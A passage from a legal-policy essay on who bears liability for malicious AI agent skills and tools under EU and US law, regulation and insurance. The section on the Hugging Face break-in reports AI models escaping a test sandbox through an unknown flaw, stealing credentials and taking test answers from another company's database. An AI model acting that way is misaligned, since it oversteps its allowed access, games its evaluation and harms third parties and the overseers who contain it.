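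The laws also differ in substance. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for claimants to use. As the directive permits, Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, but the rest of the UK need not.

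### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals and did not restrict the type of loss, so it could have helped the ten-person firm.

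The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring it back when the European Parliament debated the question in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers. She wants a new law to cover testing and development as well, an issue under discussion since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

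On the other side, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the act sufficient. However, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, another centre-right member, is among those who see gaps in the law.

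Parts of the AI Act have yet to take effect, which is a fair reason to wait before adding another law. But the Act is designed to prevent harm and punish companies that break its rules, and a fine does not repay a firm that has lost $60,000. A revived directive would help that firm prove fault, but national law would still decide whether the firm could recover purely financial losses.

### Is software a product in the United States?

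American product liability is mostly state law, and it has no general rule that software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have often focused on whether the complaint is about how a thing works or the ideas it contains.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A skill that directs an agent step by step looks more like the compass, and so more like a product.

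The leading ruling on an AI product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas it expressed. The decision only let the case proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it.

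Other courts have been less receptive. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm used to assess whether defendants were safe to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not distributed commercially. That reasoning would help the author of a free skill. In 2023, a federal judge in California hearing claims that social media harms children declined to decide whether whole platforms were products and examined each feature separately. Under that approach, an agent's permission prompt could be treated as a product even if its conversation was not.

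The ten-person firm would gain little from winning this argument, because most states exclude purely financial losses from product liability, and strict liability applies to commercial suppliers, not hobbyists. American law also has a narrower equivalent of Article 15. Under the Restatement, a disclaimer does not defeat a personal injury claim, but businesses can often contract out of liability for damaged property.

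### Bolger and the marketplaces

Strict liability in the United States can extend to everyone who sells a product, which raises the question of whether an online marketplace is a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a woman bought a replacement laptop battery from another company through Amazon, and it exploded and burned her badly. Amazon had taken the payment, stored the battery and shipped it in its own packaging. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable and also rejected its section 230 defence. A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, another California court extended this approach to a hoverboard that the third-party seller had shipped directly.

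The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. It held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote.

An agent vendor that charged for tools in its directory and took a commission would resemble Amazon in *Bolger* a little. A registry of free skills does not, because it handles no payments and earns nothing from downloads. The registry would also have a stronger section 230 defence than Amazon had, because it delivers skills by publishing them.

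### AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. An agent vendor therefore cannot blame the agent's independent choice of a bad skill, but it can still blame the skill's author. The law also applies to users, so if the client sued the ten-person firm in California, the firm could not argue that its agent had acted alone.

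The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. Companies that deploy a system would be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it.

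The headings in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) refer to harm to a "business or consumer", which suggests that a firm could bring claims that the EU directive would not allow. The bill also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which might invalidate some vendors' liability caps. Its definition of an AI system includes any "tool, or utility" that facilitates actions or decisions, but also sets a technical condition about machine learning and similar methods, which an agent would meet more easily than a page of instructions.

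The bill gained two more supporters in March 2026 but was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Several newer proposals appeared in the autumn. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, such as the firm's client, to sue the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators of agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

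Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it could override AB 316.

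## Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

Liability rules usually matter only after a loss, when a victim finds a defendant and goes to court, whereas regulation requires care beforehand. A public authority can act against a company that supplies insecure software even if nobody has yet lost money. Customers don't have to prove anything, but any fine goes to the state rather than the victim.

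Two EU laws impose security duties on suppliers of agents and tools. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. Both laws largely exempt volunteers who give software away.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission released a non-binding guide with 67 examples on 27 July 2026 and repeated both dates in its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Commission's list of frequently asked questions reached version 1.4 on 4 September, according to the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's *CRA FAQ*.

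A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an agent vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €50 million. The ten-person firm can claim at most $3,000 under its contract.

### Which tools the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, explains that the act covers software that users receive and run on their own systems, but usually not software they only access remotely. An agent installed on a laptop is therefore a product under the act. The model behind it is part of that product even if it runs in the vendor's data centre, because the agent can't work without it. An agent that exists only as a website probably falls outside the act.

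The Cyber Resilience Act usually doesn't cover a remote MCP server, unless the server is the remote part of a product from the same company. NIS2, another EU law, sets security rules for cloud providers, but generally only for medium-sized and larger ones. A two-person company that hosts a popular server may therefore have no security duties under either law, although data protection law still requires it to secure any personal data.

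It is harder to tell whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers skills that contain only English instructions, because the act defines software as something that "consists of computer code". BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* reads this as any code that lets someone give orders to a computer. A skill does give orders to a computer, but a page of English is not code in the usual sense. Skills that include scripts do contain code, so they don't raise this question.

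The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, from March 2026, confirms that source code counts as a product under the CRA if a company supplies it to customers commercially. A footnote contrasts this with product liability law, under which the Commission thought that computer code itself is not a product. That reading would help the commercial author of a Python skill defend against a claim by an injured consumer, but it comes from a footnote in a non-binding draft about a different law.

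### When free software is commercial

The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free tools. The draft guidance discusses cases that closely resemble agent tools, and Orrick reports that the final version keeps the same principles.

| How the author supplies an open-source tool | Is it a commercial supply? |
|---|---|
| Free, with a link for donations | No |
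| Free, with optional paid training | No |
| Free, but users can buy extra services through it | Yes |
| Free, but users must let the author use their data for advertising | Yes |
| Security updates only for donors | Yes |
| A free edition next to a nearly identical paid one | Only the paid edition |

The draft's examples include a free private-browsing app that lets users pay for additional servers. A payroll company that gives away a connector and sells payroll services through it seems to be doing much the same thing, so it would have a manufacturer's full duties for the connector. If a consultancy publishes a self-contained skill in the hope that readers will hire it, its case is closer to the table's row on optional training. The skill would probably not be commercial, even though product liability law may treat some promotional giveaways as commercial.

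The draft would be more lenient with individuals than with companies. It would let a lone developer sell technical support bundled with a tool, as long as the price only covers costs, which can include the developer's reasonable living expenses. The source of development funding doesn't affect whether a tool is commercial. If a bank pays a volunteer to add a feature to a free skill, and the volunteer publishes it for everyone, the skill remains non-commercial.

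The final guidance defines open-source software more broadly than the draft did, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The source code must still be public, so a vendor that shares it only with paying customers can't claim open-source treatment by attaching an MIT licence.

### Checking other people's components

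Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it integrates other people's components, so that those components don't compromise the security of its product. This includes free components from volunteers who have no duties of their own. How much the manufacturer must check depends on the risk. The recitals suggest looking for the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, and for a history of regular security updates. A manufacturer can also search public databases for known flaws or run its own tests.

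Suppose an agent vendor ships its agent with a volunteer's MIT-licensed skill for reading spreadsheets. The skill's licence disclaims all warranties, and the vendor's own terms may say "as is", but neither changes the vendor's regulatory duties. If the vendor finds a security flaw in the skill, Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to tell the volunteer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. The vendor must keep handling flaws, including those in components, for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be in use for less time.

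Article 13(5) places a duty on a vendor with money and staff, at the end of a chain in which everyone else has disclaimed responsibility. However, the duty covers only components that the vendor integrates during design and development, not skills that a customer later adds from a public registry. A vendor can therefore avoid the duty by bundling nothing and pointing its customers to a registry.

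The vendor still has to make the agent itself secure. Its risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable uses, and a vendor that lets users install strangers' skills can foresee that some will be malicious. Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act requires secure default settings and measures that limit the damage from an incident, where the assessment shows that these are relevant. According to Orrick, a vendor can't decide how much security is enough based on its own risk tolerance or on cost, and may have to change the product's design if it can't reduce the risk enough in other ways. By that standard, it would be hard to defend an agent that let an updated skill collect new passwords without asking for consent again.

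Article 4(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act allows unfinished software, such as beta features, only for a limited testing period and with a visible warning, and the recitals call for a risk assessment before release. A vendor that kept its connector feature in beta for two years might still rely on a contract clause excluding liability for beta features, but it would struggle to justify the label to a regulator.

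### Reporting attacks

Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor that learned attackers were bypassing its permission prompt would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice.

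Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This could be very important to the ten-person firm, because the Digital Services Act doesn't require a registry of free skills to warn it.

It is unclear whether the vendor has that duty when the customer installed the skill. An incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems, as happens with a poisoned skill. But the incident must also affect the product's ability to protect data or functions. The vendor would argue that its agent worked as designed and that the fault lay entirely in someone else's skill. The firm could reply that an agent that gives passwords to a third party's script has failed to protect them. The firm's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but no court has decided the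 question.

Under Article 17(4) of the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a company's liability, though the flaw still can. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a low enough turnover or balance sheet are also exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

Anyone may voluntarily report a flaw or an incident under Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act without taking on new duties. A researcher who finds a password stealer in a registry can therefore alert a national computer security incident response team as well as the registry and the code host.

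### Foundations as stewards

Much open-source software that companies depend on comes from foundations that don't sell it. The Cyber Resilience Act calls such an organisation an open-source steward if it gives sustained support to specific software intended for commercial use and keeps that software viable. Individual volunteers don't qualify because a steward must be a legal entity.

Article 24 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires open-source software stewards to have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities (Springlex, *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*). Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy in response to a reasoned request.

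A foundation's reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act depend on what it does for the software. A foundation that only manages a project's brand and collects donations doesn't have to report attacks. If it runs the project's servers, it must report severe incidents that affect them. If it also takes part in development, it must report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

Article 64 exempts stewards from all of the act's fines, though an authority can still order a steward to correct a breach. The exemption makes sense for a foundation that lives on donations, but a company can also be a steward. A company that sells one edition of its software and gives away another is a manufacturer for the paid edition and may be only a steward for the free one. It could then face a large fine over a flaw in the paid edition and none over the same flaw in the free one.

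In one example, the draft guidance treats a non-profit as the steward of a free software development kit that it publishes and its members' engineers help to maintain. The Agentic AI Foundation's work on MCP is similar, so the foundation would probably be the steward of MCP's software libraries, unless its parent, the Linux Foundation, is the legal entity that supports them. If engineers employed elsewhere wrote all the code, the foundation could argue that it takes no part in development and so doesn't have to report exploited flaws.

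Stewardship covers specific software, so it would not extend to the thousands of MCP servers that other people have written. The case for stewardship is even weaker for the Agent Skills format, because a specification for arranging files isn't software, and maintaining it doesn't make the foundation a steward of the skills that use it.

### Volunteers, registries and the firm

The anonymous author in the example gave the invoice skill away and earned nothing from it. If the author was an honest volunteer who lost the account to a thief, the Cyber Resilience Act didn't require them to protect the account with two-factor login, fix reported flaws or warn anyone about the theft, because it imposes no duties on such a person.

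A free registry is usually exempt as well. Under recital 20, hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself count as supplying it on the market. In one example from the draft guidance, a volunteer publishes a free library in a public package store, and neither the volunteer nor the store has any obligations. A registry that lists a million skills isn't their steward either, because although hosting can count as support, the registry isn't trying to keep each skill viable.

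By contrast, a vendor's directory that sold other companies' tools could be a distributor. From December 2027, a distributor must check that a product has the CE mark and that its manufacturer has given contact details. It must also stop supplying a product if information it has gives it reason to believe the product breaks the security requirements. Anonymous authors couldn't lawfully sell through such a directory, since every manufacturer must provide a name and address.

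Under the act, nobody had to check the skill used to steal from the firm, because the skill's author and the registry are exempt and the agent vendor never integrated it. Only the vendor has security duties under the act, and they concern the agent.

Even if the vendor broke those duties, the Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't give the firm a right to compensation. Consumer groups will be able to bring collective actions over breaches from 11 December 2027, but the firm isn't a consumer. It might still have a claim under national law. In Germany, someone who breaks a statute intended to protect others can owe damages even for purely financial losses, but the courts would first have to decide that the Cyber Resilience Act is such a statute and that it protects customers from theft.

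### Open-source tools under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Matching invoices to payments isn't on the list, so these duties normally wouldn't apply to the firm's agent.

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption ends if someone puts the system on the market or into service for a high-risk use. It also doesn't cover prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. An open-source agent like OpenClaw may benefit from the exemption until a company deploys it to rank job applicants.

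Most skills don't need this exemption, because a page of instructions or a short script usually isn't an AI system. A skill becomes relevant to the AI Act when someone uses it inside an AI system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the law. Suppliers that make their tools public under a free and open-source licence are excused, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

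A recruitment company might use an agent to rank applicants, with a paid MCP server to verify degrees and a free skill to extract dates from CVs. The company must sign an agreement with the server's owner, who might promise notice of changes and access to test results. The skill's author doesn't have to sign anything or answer questions. But the company remains responsible for the accuracy and security of the whole system, so if it can't establish how the skill behaves, it has to test or replace the skill.

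The rule fits poorly with agents that find their own tools. If the recruitment company's agent chose a paid tool from a registry on its own, there would be no written agreement. The simplest way to comply would be to restrict the agent to a list of approved tools, which would also reduce the danger from poisoned skills.

A user can end up with more duties than the tool's author, which few small firms would expect when installing a tool. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If the ten-person firm installed a free skill for ranking applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, while the skill's author would owe nothing under Article 25(4).

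### What the AI omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI omnibus. The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The duty to have written agreements with tool suppliers was postponed to the same dates. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from that ban.

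| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The AI Act's new ban on abusive sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until December 2027 a recruitment company can build an agent from paid tools without any of the agreements that Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require. The two laws should fit together reasonably well once both apply. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that is shown to meet that act's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity rule.

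### Are the exemptions justified?

The case for sparing volunteers these duties is strong. A manufacturer must assess risks, write technical documentation, keep it for at least ten years and be ready to report an attack within 24 hours. If the paperwork took only 20 hours per skill, the million skills that Anthropic counts would need 20 million hours of work, much of it for tools that hardly anyone uses. Most volunteers would stop publishing, and many wouldn't know about the rules. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66% of open-source practitioners are unaware of the act's deadline and unready for it.

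A company that builds a free component into its product is also better placed to check it than the volunteer who wrote it, because the company knows what the component will do in the product and what data it will touch. One good check protects all of the company's customers, and the sale price can cover the cost. The volunteer often knows the code better but can't foresee every product that will use it.

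That second argument depends on such a company existing. It works for a code library, which is of little use until a developer builds it into something. But many skills are finished tools that an accountant can install without a developer. The accountant's firm then has to do the integrator's job, with no security staff and perhaps no ability to read the script. The Commission's draft also considered tools that people download directly, including a free command-line program, and left them outside the act too, but people who install command-line programs generally know more about software than people who ask an agent to sort their invoices.

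It would be more sensible to interpret the agent vendor's existing duties broadly than to extend the full duties to volunteers. The vendor is already a manufacturer, and it decides what any skill can do once installed. Extending the duties to volunteers would remove many harmless tools and do little to stop thieves, who ignore the law anyway. However, relying on the vendor's duties depends on how strictly national authorities interpret "reasonably foreseeable use", and they can't enforce the main duties for another year.

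The Cyber Resilience Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. Users, manufacturers or public bodies could pay for these, so volunteers wouldn't have to. A vendor could, for example, fund checks on the 500 skills that its customers install most. Fermigier reports that, as of mid-September, the scheme did not yet exist and the EU's official journal had not published any of the harmonised standards that manufacturers are supposed to follow.

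## Who has reason to pay for safety

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on companies that supply products commercially, so most checks on free tools happen only if someone thinks the checks are worth paying for. Since the 1960s, economists and legal scholars have studied when the law gives people a reason to pay for precautions, and their main results apply to agent tools with little adjustment.

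### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place each loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it for the least money. That party then has reason to weigh the cost of prevention against the cost of accidents.

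If the 5,000 users of a small hypothetical registry each spent half an hour a year reading the scripts in new skills, their time would cost $100,000 at $40 an hour, and many of them would not understand what they read. A scanner and a part-time reviewer might cost the registry $15,000. Others can take some precautions at lower cost than the registry. Only the author can turn on two-factor login for the account that publishes a skill, and the agent vendor can add a consent prompt once for all its customers.

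Courts use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour after the employee in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if B is less than P × L.

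Economists usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time. If a $100 safeguard cuts a firm's yearly chance of losing $85,000 from 1% to 0.4%, it prevents an expected loss of $510 and is well worth having.

### Bearing only a share of the loss

A safeguard that costs B and prevents expected losses of D is worth buying for society if

B < D

A party that bears only a share s of those losses will buy it only if

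B < sD

Suppose the registry's $15,000 of screening would prevent $250,000 of user losses a year, for a net gain to society of $235,000. The registry itself would save money only if it bore more than 6% of those losses, because $15,000 is 6% of $250,000. If it bore 2%, it would spend $15,000 to save $5,000.

In the United States, section 230 and the registry's own terms reduce its share of the losses to almost zero. A court applying the Hand formula would probably call the failure to screen careless, since it would compare the $15,000 with the whole $250,000, but courts usually dismiss the case under section 230 before reaching that question. In the European Union, the registry may bear some of the losses that occur after it learns about a malicious tool.

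Dividing responsibility among several parties can also weaken their incentives to pay for safety. If the author, registry, vendor and user each bore a quarter of the losses, none would pay for a safeguard that cost 40% of the losses it prevented. The registry would still pay for screening, which costs less than its share of the losses prevented.

### Authors with little to lose

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that defendants like the skill's author ignore any loss beyond their own assets, and so take too little care.

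The author of the invoice skill has $5,000. Assume that securing the publishing account would cost the author $120 a year in equipment and time, and would cut the yearly chance of a hijacked update from 3% to 1%. With $85,000 at stake, this would prevent an expected loss of $1,700 a year. Under strict liability, it would reduce the author's expected payments by only $100 (2% of $5,000), so the author would save $20 a year by leaving the account unsecured.

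Negligence law works better here because a careful author owes nothing even if the hijacking happens anyway. Spending the $120 would then remove the author's entire expected liability of $150 (3% of $5,000). Shavell showed more generally that negligence rules can induce proper care from people who are too poor for strict liability to influence, though not from the very poorest.

Anonymity largely removes this advantage. If victims could identify the author only one time in ten, the expected liability would fall from $150 to $15. The author can also cover a smaller share of the losses as a skill becomes popular. If the bad update hit 100 firms, the total loss would be $8.5 million, and the author's savings would cover less than 0.06% of it. The threat of damages will hardly deter an author who publishes a password stealer on purpose.

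### Users who cannot judge quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. His main example was used cars, but a market in paid skills would work the same way. Suppose an accountant would pay $20 a year for a carefully maintained skill and $5 for a poorly maintained one. If half the skills are carefully maintained and buyers cannot tell which, the accountant will offer about $12.50. An author who spends $15 per user on careful maintenance then loses money and leaves. Once buyers realise that only poorly maintained skills remain, the price falls to $5.

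The price of a free skill cannot fall, but its author often wants installs, recognition or new customers. Users who cannot see how carefully an author works will choose by description and popularity, so extra work on security does not help the author get any of these. An attacker can also buy popularity cheaply, as the thieves on skills.sh did for their copied skills.

Akerlof suggested that guarantees, brand names and licensing can repair markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Most developers of free tools give up the guarantee by using a standard licence, so users cannot tell careful developers from careless ones by their disclaimers. ClawHub makes this worse by requiring one licence for all skills and banning paid skills. Brands still help, because users can infer something about a skill from the reputation of a well-known software company, but relying on brands favours large companies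 over unknown volunteers.

### Reputation, customers and volunteers

A registry may screen its tools even if it bears none of the losses. If screening brings it R in extra business and goodwill, it will pay for screening when B is less than sD + R. At a share of 2%, the registry in the example will screen only if R exceeds $10,000. It would reach that with one corporate customer that pays $12,000 a year for a private catalogue and would leave if the registry stopped screening.

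A volunteer registry has few customers to lose. Safety work also improves a company's reputation only if people can see it, so a company may gain more from displaying a green badge than from improving the scanner behind it.

Users also need a reason to be careful, because some would install anything they found if a registry had to compensate every victim in full. Courts can limit this by reducing awards to careless users, but a fair reduction depends on what the user could have noticed. An accountant, for example, can refuse to give an invoice skill access to the payroll account but cannot be expected to find a malicious line in a script.

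The simple formula's most serious omission is the value of tools that volunteers might withdraw. If liability led them to remove skills worth more than $235,000 a year to the registry's users, the loss would exceed the gain from screening. That is only $47 per user, which a good invoice skill could save in an afternoon. The risk of withdrawal is a strong reason not to impose the cost on authors, but a much weaker reason to exempt a wealthy vendor.

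### Could users and registries strike a bargain?

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that if people can bargain at no cost, they will agree on the efficient precaution whichever side the law makes responsible. By that reasoning, the registry's 5,000 users should be willing to pay it to do the screening, which would save them an average of $50 each and cost them $3 each.

Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and here it would be expensive. Most users do not know the risk and have no convenient way to organise. Each would also prefer others to pay, because removing a malicious skill protects everyone, whether or not they paid. Some users never visit the registry themselves because their agent does. The firm's client, whose records leaked, would not be part of the negotiation.

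A bargain is much more realistic between an agent vendor and a large customer. A bank buying 10,000 subscriptions could ask for a list of approved tools, detailed logs and a higher liability cap, and it has lawyers to negotiate them. If the vendor then builds the approved list into its product for all customers, the ten-person firm benefits from the list too, but not from the bank's higher cap.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

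In July 2026, AI agents from one company broke into another company's systems, an early test of who pays when no contract settles the matter. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made them less likely to refuse harmful tasks. OpenAI (2026) reports that the test environment's only network access was through a program for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access.

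They then inferred that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded files. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Tool registries also accept files from strangers, and any that process those files automatically face a similar danger.

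Hugging Face was in much the same position as the firm's client, since it had never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiment. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences and for a public record of what the agents did. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue had not sued and that OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request. Both sides had money, lawyers and a good idea of the facts, unlike most users of a free skill. But the dispute was also about whether the cause was a new kind of autonomous attack or a badly configured test environment, which affects what OpenAI might owe.

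OpenAI still had strong reasons to spend money on the problem. It was preparing to go public, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, expects the company's handling of the incident to affect the share price. Forlini reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate, worth $4 million to $15 million, although some of this may have come out of its existing research budget.

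Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that new safeguards increased the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, so the whole increase can't be attributed to concern about reputation. Still, the case suggests that publicity can make a large company pay for safety without a court order, though a poisoned skill used to steal from one small firm will attract far less attention.

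### How insurance can price the risk

Insurance gives people a reason to take care before anything goes wrong if careful customers pay less. If the expected loss from bad tools is again $85 per firm each year, an insurer that adds 40% for its costs and profit would charge $119. If using a list of approved tools halved that loss, the premium could fall to about $60.

Insurance affects the choices of whoever buys it, so a policy for the firm does not by itself make the registry more careful. Once the insurer has paid the firm, it can usually sue whoever caused the loss, but it faces the same defenses the firm would have faced, including any valid disclaimer and section 230. However, because insurers see many claims, they could notice that one registry causes a lot of them and charge its users more, which would put some pressure on the registry even though courts could not.

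### Policies that now exclude AI

For years, ordinary business insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. One of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). The form defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content such as text or code. That would include nearly any agent built on a language model.

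Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* reports that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. The insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had also asked regulators to approve new AI exclusions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Customers may not notice the change. The law firm Fenwick warns that cover can shrink through revised definitions or application questions as well as through an obvious exclusion.

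The general liability exclusion matters less to the ten-person firm than it seems, because such policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their physical property. Even without the exclusion, they would normally not have paid for a stolen bank balance or a client's leaked records. The firm needs cyber or crime insurance for those losses.

Estimates of the hidden risk come largely from people with a commercial interest in it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC certifies and insures agents, and that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report. The Financial Times covered it on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face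 disclosed the break-in. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, which summarises that coverage, reports that some industry figures consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest. The standard forms have changed, whether or not the estimates are accurate.

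### How cyber insurers responded to the break-in

Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. After the break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most were clarifying how existing cover applies to AI. QBE said it would continue to cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. The London broker Ed Ventham saw agents as a way for attackers to chain more steps together, according to Insurance Business' *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*.

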